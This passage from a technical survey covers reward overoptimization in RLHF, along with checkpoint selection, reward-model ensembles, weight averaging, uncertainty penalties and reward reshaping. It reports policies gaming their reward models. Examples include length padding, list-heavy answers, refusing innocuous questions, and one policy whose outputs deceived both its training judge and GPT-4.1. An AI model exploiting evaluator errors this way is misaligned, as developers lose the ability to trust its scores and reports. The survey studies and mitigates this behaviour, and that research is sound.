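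The method also works for two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n samples one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(λ · score), so a developer can reduce optimization by lowering λ without changing n. Best-of-Poisson picks the best of N responses, where N is 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. If the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed to reach the same proxy reward. A developer can therefore use it to estimate how KL-regularized policies with different β would perform, without training them.

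In experiments with proxies of only 44 million parameters, tuning found the peak in gold reward wherever there was one. In some runs gold reward fell from the start, so a single draw was best. In others it fell or stayed flat before rising at large n. The calibration batch must also be large enough to represent the highest-scoring responses. At n = 1,000, the selected response is in the top 0.1% of responses 63% of the time, so the estimate depends mostly on about one response in a thousand.

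### Choosing a checkpoint

There is no comparable formula for a policy in training, so developers save checkpoints, score them by some measure other than the training reward, and keep the best. Some warning signs need no outside evaluator, such as the gradient norm or responses that are outliers in the internal representation of a reward model called InfoRM, but these signs don't measure quality.

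A second reward model can be used to choose when to stop optimizing. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and scored the policies trained against one model with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model gave lower scores. Under the law above, holding back half the data lowers the ceiling only slightly, from 3.90σ with 100,000 comparisons to 3.72σ with 50,000 when p = 1%. But the paper warns that the two models may fail in the same places.

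A checkpoint selector is more useful when its errors differ from those of the training reward model. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained mainly for harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model rewarded these refusals, while a held-out one penalized them. *PragReST* (2026) selects checkpoints on new questions but scores them with the same judge that supplies the training reward. This can reveal overfitting to the training questions, but not exploitation of the judge.

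Because a noisy score may dip without any real decline, *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping after two consecutive falls in a held-out score and returning to the best checkpoint. In a simulation of a computing cluster, 60% of RLHF runs peaked and declined while the rest kept improving. The rule stopped 99% of the declining runs and 1.5% of the improving ones, whereas stopping at a fixed point ended 64.5% of the improving runs. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, compared with less than 1% when evaluating after every 30%. The curves were simulated, so these figures apply only to real runs whose curves have similar shapes and noise.

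The best of many noisy scores also tends to be too high, which is regressional Goodhart again. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points compared with using a fixed training length. Part of that gain may be real improvement. To find out, a developer can rescore the chosen checkpoint on data not used to choose it.

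Fresh human ratings avoid the errors of automated judges but are slow and expensive to collect. With N comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.5/√N, so distinguishing 52% from 50% at two standard errors takes 2,500 comparisons for one pair of checkpoints. Automated judges can require a lot of compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used as many processors to run a judge that reasons before scoring as to train the policy. Scoring a few checkpoints takes far less compute, since the judge doesn't have to grade every training response.

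Selecting checkpoints is easier for a judge than selecting responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that a judge may rank whole models well and still choose badly among responses to one prompt. Choosing a checkpoint also puts little optimization pressure on the selector. If 20 checkpoints were independent draws, taking the best would amount to only 2 nats of optimization.

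The greater danger is that the policy has already learned to exploit errors that the selector shares with the reward model. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a small judge that had learned from a much larger one. The policy learned to produce responses that deceived both judges. On a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, it won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above far more capable models. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training, but as a selector it would still have favored the deceptive policy. The group discovered the deception by reading the responses.

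## Combining several reward models

A second reward model can be used in training as well as in choosing a checkpoint, so that the policy has to score well on several reward models at once. Researchers hope that an ensemble of reward models trained in slightly different ways will agree where there are enough comparisons to determine the answer and disagree where there are not. A response that exploits one model's error should then score poorly with the others.

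Reward models with similar validation accuracy can still disagree about which output is best. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of 3 billion parameters to judge summaries of Reddit posts, changing only the random seeds. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of the models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run, and 26% of the time if they did not.

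### Rules for combining scores

Let r₁, …, r_k be the scores that k reward models give to one response, and let m be their mean. The main rules are

mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

minimum: min(r₁, …, r_k)

mean minus variance: m − λ · [(r₁ − m)² + … + (r_k − m)²]/k

median: the middle score

The example below applies them to four invented responses, with five reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance | Median |
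|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| B: bad, but one model overrates it | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | −1.25 | 0.3 |
| C: excellent, but one model underrates it | −0.6, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.79 | 1.6 |
| D: bad, but all five overrate it | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 2.0 |

Among A, B and C, the mean picks the bad response, because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. The minimum and the variance penalty pick A, and the median picks C. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, but a single low score can also rule out a good response. The median tolerates errors in two of the five models but fails when three are wrong. Every rule ranks D above the other three.

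The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score quadruples the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtracted the standard deviation, which only doubles when the scores double.

The scores also need a common zero. Because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, each model may add a different constant to its scores for a prompt. These constants don't matter for the mean, because they shift it equally for every response to the prompt. But if one model's scores for a prompt are 10 below the others', the minimum is always that model's score and the other four have no influence. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss, 0.01 · (r(x, a) + r(x, b))², which pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

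### Ensembles that differ in fine-tuning seed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-reward experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles. Their gold reward model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labelers. The five members of each ensemble trained on the same data and differed only in random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer.

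The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all raised the final gold reward above the average for single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward still peaked and then declined under the mean, but it did not decline in this range under the minimum or the variance penalty.

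Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped the gold reward from declining during training and barely lowered the reward reached. With noisy labels, this combination prevented the decline for 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to avoid the decline, and its policy ended with a much lower gold reward. A weak KL penalty is therefore enough with an ensemble.

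With noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, averaging the reward models produced nearly all of the gain in best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n beat the single-model versions on 72.3% of prompts using the mean and 73.8% using the variance penalty. The penalty mattered more with PPO, where the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. This may be partly because PPO moves the policy toward outputs on which the reward models disagree. In the noisy runs with 44-million-parameter proxies, the variance between models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty.

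Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. Choosing the single reward model with the lowest validation loss did not work as a substitute for an ensemble. In one set of five models, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized under best-of-n, while some with lower losses were.

The setting favored ensembles in one respect, because random label flips have no pattern and so don't lead every member to learn the same wrong preference. Every member would learn a habit of real labelers, such as choosing the longer answer.

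### Ensembles that differ in pretraining seed

All members of those ensembles started from the same pretrained network. To find out how much this limits the ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times, which let them compare ensembles of five models from one pretraining run with ensembles of one model from each run. Their summarization and dialogue data came from human labelers.

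The advantage of separate pretraining is visible even without ensembling. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models selected the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21. The gain was 89% as large when measured by models from the same pretraining run, and only 76% as large when measured by models from other runs. Some of the selecting model's errors therefore come from its pretraining, and averaging it with models from the same run can't cancel them. The gap was no smaller for large models than for small ones.

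The next table gives win rates against samples from the supervised model for best-of-64 summaries chosen using 3-billion-parameter reward models. The judge was a larger T5 reward model. Using a single reward model gave an average win rate of 85.3%.

| Rule | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
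| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

The source of diversity among the reward models mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. The plain mean did best except with the smallest reward models, where the cautious rules did slightly better. These models probably have the largest individual errors.

Reinforcement learning still produced overoptimization. With the smallest reward models on the summarization task, weakening the KL penalty from β = 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average score from −0.40 to −1.78 for a single model. For the mean of five separately pretrained models, the score fell from −0.37 to −0.82. With larger reward models, this judge's scores showed no such decline for the separately pretrained ensembles. But the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, and scores from a second judge not trained on that data, Google's PaLM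 2, showed more overoptimization.

All the models in an ensemble shared some errors. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the posts became about twice as long. In a third task, where the reward was the factual consistency of news summaries, the policy learned to write very short summaries with few numbers, and ensembles helped little.

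Policies trained against individual members developed the same habits, although only three of the five developed the one involving lists. The ensemble in these tests averaged its members' scores, so taking the minimum might have caught an error that one member didn't share. No rule for combining scores can remove an error that all members share, as with response D.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but can underestimate it far from the training data. There, all five reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, as they apparently did with response length, so the models don't always disagree when their scores are unreliable.

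### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes five times the memory and computation of running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the members' weights φ₁, …, φ_M:

φ_avg = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M

The result is a single network, so scoring a response takes one forward pass however many members went into it. Training still takes as much compute as it does for an ordinary ensemble.

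Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually gives a useless network, because the same function can be stored in many incompatible arrangements of weights. It works here if the members satisfy a condition named linear mode connectivity. For any λ between 0 and 1, the network with weights (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ must be at least as accurate as the same mixture of the two accuracies:

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) · Acc(φ₁) + λ · Acc(φ₂)

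Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tend to satisfy this condition because fine-tuning moves their weights only a little, whereas networks trained from scratch don't, even with the same random starting weights. So WARM can't use the separately pretrained models that gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best results. Its reward models differ instead in data order, learning rate, dropout rate and, in one variant, the checkpoint of the supervised model they start from.

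Averaging the members' weights gives nearly the same scores as averaging their outputs when the weights are close together. The two methods differ most on mislabeled training examples. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the labels and found that the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble did. It was also slightly more accurate on summaries from other policies.

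Their explanation uses a simplified two-layer network. Suppose that each training run learns to use feature j with probability p_j. A run that learns it both detects the feature in the first layer and gives it weight in the second. Averaging the scores of many such runs gives the feature a weight of p_j. Averaging the network weights averages each layer separately, so the feature is scaled by p_j twice:

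weight in the averaged scores: p_j

weight in the averaged network: p_j²

If one run in five learns a quirk that helps it memorize a wrong label, that quirk has a weight of 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the averaged network. A general feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods, so weight averaging does nothing about an error that every run learns. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each member relies on length, the average probably will too.

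They tested WARM by training policies to summarize Reddit posts, with another language model supplying the preference labels. A policy trained against the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. The model that had labeled the data also judged these comparisons, so the result shows better agreement with that model, not necessarily with people. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the extra four were less accurate. When only two models were combined, policies trained with WARM also scored higher on a larger control reward model than policies trained on averaged outputs. They didn't test averaging the outputs of more than two models because of the computation required.

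A single weight-averaged network can't show how much the original reward models disagree, so it can't be used with methods that take the minimum reward or penalize variance. Judging by Eisenstein and colleagues' results, this loss is modest. Google has since used weight-averaged reward models in its training runs.

### Sharing most of the network

Sharing most weights among the members also saves memory. The version that uses the least memory has one Transformer with several output layers, or heads, each producing its own score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter network, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Under PPO, gold reward rose and then fell as usual with a single reward model, but the three-headed model largely avoided the fall. Because all heads take the same internal representation as input, their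 scores can't differ over anything it leaves out.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow more variety among ensemble members. Each member adds a product BA of two thin matrices to the shared weight matrix W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. This saves memory more than computation, because every member still needs its own pass through the network. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes both designs and reports that training only the adapters did not work well, because the shared Transformer had never learned to predict rewards. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a comparison of the two designs found adapters more effective than separate heads against overoptimization. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*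 (2024) combines adapters with a penalty for disagreement between members.

All these designs share one pretraining run, so they inherit the weakness of ensembles that differ only in fine-tuning seed.

### How correlated errors limit the gain

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for this limit. Suppose that J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

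variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the scores around their mean. Adding members shrinks the first expression only as far as ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, five models have the same error variance as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models can do better than two. Disagreement shrinks as the correlation rises, so the members look most trustworthy when their errors are most alike.

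In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four evaluators were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error shared by all four.

However, even a small reduction in variance is useful. If the errors are normally distributed with variance v, the ensemble mean overstates the quality of the best of n responses by at most √(2v · log n) on average. Dividing v by 1.5 lets log n grow by a factor of 1.5 with the same bound, so n can increase from 100 to 1,000, for example. By this estimate, an ensemble delays overoptimization but does not prevent it.

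*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for trained policies. If the reward models are unbiased, the policy's expected gold reward approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√n as the number of models n grows. If they share a bias, the expected gold reward levels off below the optimum.

The scores alone also cannot reveal an error that all the models share, because they would be the same if a response's true quality were higher and every model's error on it were lower by the same amount. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, as it does for the automatic checks that Moya and colleagues studied.

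Using reward models from different developers should make their errors less correlated, but recent tests are discouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained on the average verdict of four language models from different families. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems improved, then declined while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which made the ensemble easier to exploit. The experiment also used only the mean, but in a 2026 comparison described later, taking the minimum over two families did worse than no mitigation. A likely reason is that reward models from different developers often learn from the same data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models favor the phrasing of certain language models, and traces this to widely used preference datasets that consist mostly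 of those models' responses.

The evidence that ensembles beat a typical single model is more consistent. When Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, the ensemble picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the other combination rules they tried reliably beat the plain mean. The solutions came from a model with only 360 million parameters, which rarely solved the problems, so the result is weak evidence about stronger policies.

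A developer could also spend the same resources on one larger reward model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization results, the mean of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models had a best-of-64 win rate of 85.0%, compared with 85.3% for a single 3-billion-parameter model. Five 220-million-parameter models had a win rate of 72.1%, compared with 79.2% for a single 770-million-parameter model. In the dialogue task, the five 770-million-parameter models were slightly ahead of the 3-billion-parameter model, at 79.2% to 77.9%. For about the same number of parameters, an ensemble was at best slightly better than a single larger model, and it required five pretraining runs.

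## Estimating uncertainty with a single reward model

A single reward model can supply an uncertainty estimate with almost no extra computation, because its score is a simple function of its last-layer embedding. This embedding, e, is a vector of several thousand numbers computed for each prompt and response, and the score is its dot product with a weight vector φ. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the embedding's quality comes from pretraining on vast amounts of text, whereas φ depends entirely on the preference data. A score is therefore uncertain when the response's embedding points in a direction that is rare in the preference data.

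### The width from the last layer

Let M be the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix that makes M invertible. Suppose that the true weights φ* lie in an ellipsoid around the fitted weights φ̂:

(φ* − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ* − φ̂) ≤ b²

The error in a score is eᵀ(φ* − φ̂), which is also the dot product of M^(−1/2)e and M^(1/2)(φ* − φ̂). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it is no larger than the product of their lengths:

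|error| ≤ b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

For example, suppose the embeddings have two coordinates and the data contain 100 responses at (2, 0) and four at (0, 1). If we ignore the small extra term, M is diagonal with entries 400 and 4. A new response at (1, 0) has a width of √(1/400) = 0.05, and one at (0, 1) has a width of √(1/4) = 0.5, so the second score is ten times as uncertain. With 4,096 coordinates, computing each width takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process one token.

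However, this M is flawed because it adds up single responses, while comparisons give information only about differences between responses. Suppose that each of 100 pairs compares (2, 1) with (2, −1). The diagonal entries of M are then 800 and 200, and a response at (4, 0) has a width of only 0.14. But the first coordinate cancels in every comparison, so nobody can tell from the data whether a larger value of it is good or bad. A matrix built from differences, like the one Zhu and colleagues used for their pessimistic estimate, would give this response a high uncertainty.

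The proof that φ* lies in the ellipsoid assumes an infinitely wide network, and the full bound includes a constant for errors in the embedding. Zhang and colleagues chose b² by trying 1, 5, 10 and 15. The widths therefore rank responses by uncertainty but aren't calibrated error bars.

To test the widths, the group trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO and no KL penalty, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The average width grew with the gap between proxy and gold reward. Estimates from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models followed the gap less closely, especially on Reddit summaries. Both the width and the gap tend to rise during training, so this is better evidence that widths can be used to detect overoptimization than that they can be used to identify the overrated response among several.

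### A worst case for the whole policy

The simplest use of the width is to subtract it from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, instead looks for the weights in the ellipsoid that are worst for the policy as a whole. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of some reference responses, here the preferred ones in the dataset. The policy's lowest plausible advantage over them is

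gᵀφ̂ − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

which has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic value. The minimum occurs at φ̂ − b · M⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g), so during training each response earns

r(x, y) − b · eᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

with the usual KL penalty on top.

AdvPO is less cautious than subtracting each response's width separately. With the first matrix above, if half of a policy's responses differ from the reference average by (0, 1) and half by (0, −1), g is zero and AdvPO deducts nothing, whereas separate deductions would average 0.5b. An error in the second weight overrates one half as much as it underrates the other, so the policy's average reward is still correct.

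Zhang and colleagues compared policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. The reward models were trained on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people settled the cases where its verdicts conflicted. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31%–20% | 75%–18% |
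| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%–25% | 55%–39% |
| Subtracting each response's width | 36%–24.5% | 67%–30% |
| Ensemble of three smaller models | 43%–30.5% | 77%–20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

On Reddit summaries, AdvPO's reference responses seem to matter more than its uncertainty estimates. AdvPO beats the version without reference responses by 57 points, but it beats PPO with reference responses by only 16 points, or about 1.7 standard errors.

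### Laplace approximations

A Bayesian derivation leads to a similar width and builds it from differences. The Laplace approximation treats the weights as normally distributed around their fitted values, with a covariance given by the curvature of the training loss. For the last layer under the Bradley-Terry model, the curvature is

H = Σ σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) · uuᵀ + λI

where u is the difference between the two embeddings in a pair, m is the difference between their scores, and λ sets the strength of the prior. The standard deviation of a score is then √(eᵀH⁻¹e). Other Bayesian methods change what the reward model learns, but this one leaves the trained scores as they are.

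In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) extend the approximation from the last layer to all the weights of a low-rank adapter. The score isn't linear in those weights, so they linearize it, and the gradient of the score with respect to the weights replaces e. They then subtract a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from the score.

Their test used a proxy with only 70 million parameters, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Under best-of-n, the gold reward of the responses chosen by the ordinary proxy fell at large n, and both penalties improved it considerably. An ensemble also beat the ordinary proxy, and applying the Laplace approximation to every member did better still. The formula for that combination assumes the members' errors are independent, so it gives five equally uncertain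 members a standard deviation 55% lower than that of one. Members trained on the same comparisons share much of their uncertainty, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can also learn to predict a range of rewards directly. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed such a model for GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and updates the policy in proportion to their advantages. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In one of their examples, a concise and useful answer scores 8, but a wordy answer that ignores the request for brevity scores 20 and raises the mean of the four responses to 9. The concise answer's advantage is −0.15 and the wordy one's is +1.66, so training discourages the concise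 answer.

One method trains a reward model to output a series of quantiles and uses the median as the reward. The uncertainty interval is the narrowest block of neighboring quantiles that spans a set number of them. That number is chosen on held-out data so that the intervals contain, say, 90% of observed rewards. The policy update then gives less weight to responses with wide intervals. The coverage guarantee holds only if the policy's responses are statistically interchangeable with the held-out ones, which stops being true once the policy is optimized.

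Quantiles also measure a different kind of uncertainty from the widths above. They describe how much labels vary for responses of a given kind, which depends largely on how much annotators disagree. Suppose that people have compared two jokes four times and split evenly. The estimated difference in reward is zero, with a standard error of 1. If they still split evenly after 10,000 comparisons, the estimate is still zero and the standard error falls to 0.02, but the next person is still equally likely to choose either joke.

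A reward model's uncertainty can come from a lack of data or from disagreement among annotators, and only a lack of data indicates that a response is unfamiliar. Penalizing uncertainty that comes from disagreement steers the policy away from matters of taste. It may also miss strange text, because a network can extrapolate a narrow range of scores as easily as a single score. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), Lou and colleagues model both kinds of uncertainty by combining ensembles with heads that output distributions.

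### How large the penalty should be

Given a distribution p of possible rewards for a response, a developer still needs a single number for training. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two candidates. The first extends the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, in which exp(r/β) acts as a likelihood, by averaging that likelihood over p. The second imagines an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q and pays β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The effective rewards are

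Bayesian: β log E[exp(r/β)]

robust: −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

If p is normal with mean μ and variance v, these equal μ + v/(2β) and μ − v/(2β). Uncertainty therefore raises the reward under the Bayesian reading and lowers it under the robust one. The two agree only if v = 0 or in the limit β → ∞, where both approach μ.

The robust version includes several ensemble rules as special cases. It approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. When p is normal, it equals the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β). This value of λ requires the adversary to have the same β as the policy, which Hahami and colleagues assume for simplicity, acknowledging that the two could differ.

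The normal formula can fail badly at the small β common in practice. In the last section's table of invented scores, response C has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.82. At β = 0.01, λ is 50 and the formula gives −39.8, although the lowest of the five scores is −0.6. The exact robust formula gives −0.58. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of p. That advice is safe only when β is large relative to the spread of the scores.

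Uncertainty alone does not require a penalty either. The usual RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over p leaves only μ, with no bonus or deduction. The penalty comes from assuming an adversary, which makes sense if p itself may be wrong. Hahami and colleagues' argument is purely theoretical.

### Advantages that could change sign

AdvPO uses the same worst case for every response, whereas SignCert-PO, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers a separate one for each. It uses a variant of GRPO in which the advantage A is simply a response's reward minus the group's mean. The sign of A determines whether the update makes the response more or less likely, so SignCert-PO measures how easily that sign could flip.

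Let D be the distance between the response's embedding and the group's average embedding. Changing the last-layer weights by a vector of length ε changes A by at most εD. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

Δ = |A|/D

and the worst case for a given ε is A · (1 − ε/Δ), which replaces A in the update. With ε = 0.25, a response with A = 0.5 and D = 1 has Δ = 0.5, and its advantage shrinks to 0.25. An outlier with A = 2 and D = 10 has Δ = 0.2, and its advantage becomes −0.5, so training makes the higher-scoring response less likely.

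The method sets ε to a quantile of Δ in each batch, from the 10th to the 50th percentile. Setting ε to the 40th percentile reverses the update for 40% of the responses. Some of these reversals are hard to justify because they make a response slightly above average less likely, or one slightly below average more likely.

SignCert-PO needs neither extra reward models nor the preference data. The tradeoff is that it treats every direction in the embedding as equally uncertain, so Δ measures how fragile a score is, not how much data supports it. The paper shows that replacing D with √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where d is the response's embedding minus the group average, would make Δ equal to the number of posterior standard deviations between A and zero.

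The next table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by the gold model. The ensemble has three smaller reward models, and the behavior-supported method comes from Dai and colleagues.

| | Reddit, Pythia 1B | Reddit, Qwen 1.5B | Reddit, Pythia 2.8B | Reddit, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO variant alone | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
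| Ensemble with penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Behavior-supported | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though several margins are small and some of the other methods' figures come from single runs. Its largest gain, with Pythia 1B, would be smaller if training without it were stopped at the right time. The GRPO variant alone reached 55.8% at its best checkpoint before collapsing, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. Most of the gain came from discounting responses with small advantages, since a version that ignored the embeddings reached 54.3%. Gold reward still collapsed under SignCert-PO when the KL coefficient was 0.001.

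### Calibration and confident errors

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four kinds of uncertainty estimate: ensembles of small heads, ensembles of adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout, which repeatedly switches off random parts of a network. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method, and the methods with fixed embeddings benefited greatly from starting with a network already trained as a reward model.

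In the calibration tests shown for two base models, predicted preference probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. The errors of the upper and lower bounds were below 0.01, but this measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would also score well. All these tests used a fixed benchmark, and none involved training a policy. A reward model that is well calibrated on the benchmark can still be overconfident about the text a policy produces after optimization.

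Even good calibration to the labels doesn't protect against a preference that labelers share but that doesn't reflect quality. If they consistently choose longer answers, there is plenty of data and little disagreement, so both kinds of uncertainty are low. The matrix M doesn't depend on the labels, so reversing every label would reverse the reward model's ranking but leave every width unchanged.

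Such an error can also go undetected further from the data, because the score and the width both grow in proportion to distance along a fixed direction in the embedding. In the first example, a response at (t, 0) has a width of 0.05t. If the first weight is 1 and b is 2, the score minus b times the width is 0.9t. The policy can therefore raise this penalized score by increasing t as far as the network's embeddings allow, whether or not people want more of that feature.

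## Reshaping, bounding and constraining the reward

If the reward levels off at high scores, the policy gains little by pushing them higher, even where uncertainty estimates wouldn't detect a problem. Developers can reshape scores this way because preference data don't determine what the policy should maximize. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding any amount C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. The differences measure how reliably people choose one response over another, not how much better it is. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, so the difference in reward is large although the improvement is small.

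Applying an increasing function to the reward model's scores doesn't change how they rank the responses to a prompt, so best-of-n with one reward model still picks the same response. The transformation does affect policy training, because the KL-regularized optimum π* depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order.

### Centering, scaling and squashing

Centering subtracts the score of a reference response, usually one that π₀ gave to the same prompt:

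z = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

This shifts the reward by C(x), so it doesn't affect π*. But it does make zero a meaningful reference point, which matters for any function that bends at a particular point.

The next table shows how much reward a policy gains by raising z by 1 from each of four starting points. In this example, the values of z seen so far have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and lie between −4 and 6.

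| Reward | −3 to −2 | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered: z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standardized: (z − 1)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Min-max: (z + 4)/10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid: σ(z) | 0.072 | 0.231 | 0.072 | 0.004 |
| Log-sigmoid: log σ(z) | 0.922 | 0.380 | 0.078 | 0.004 |

Standardizing and min-max scaling with fixed constants only change the reward's units, which is equivalent to changing β. Clipping abruptly removes the incentive to raise the score further, while the sigmoid removes it gradually. The sigmoid and log-sigmoid behave almost the same for high scores, but for low scores the sigmoid is almost flat, while the log-sigmoid keeps a strong incentive to improve bad responses.

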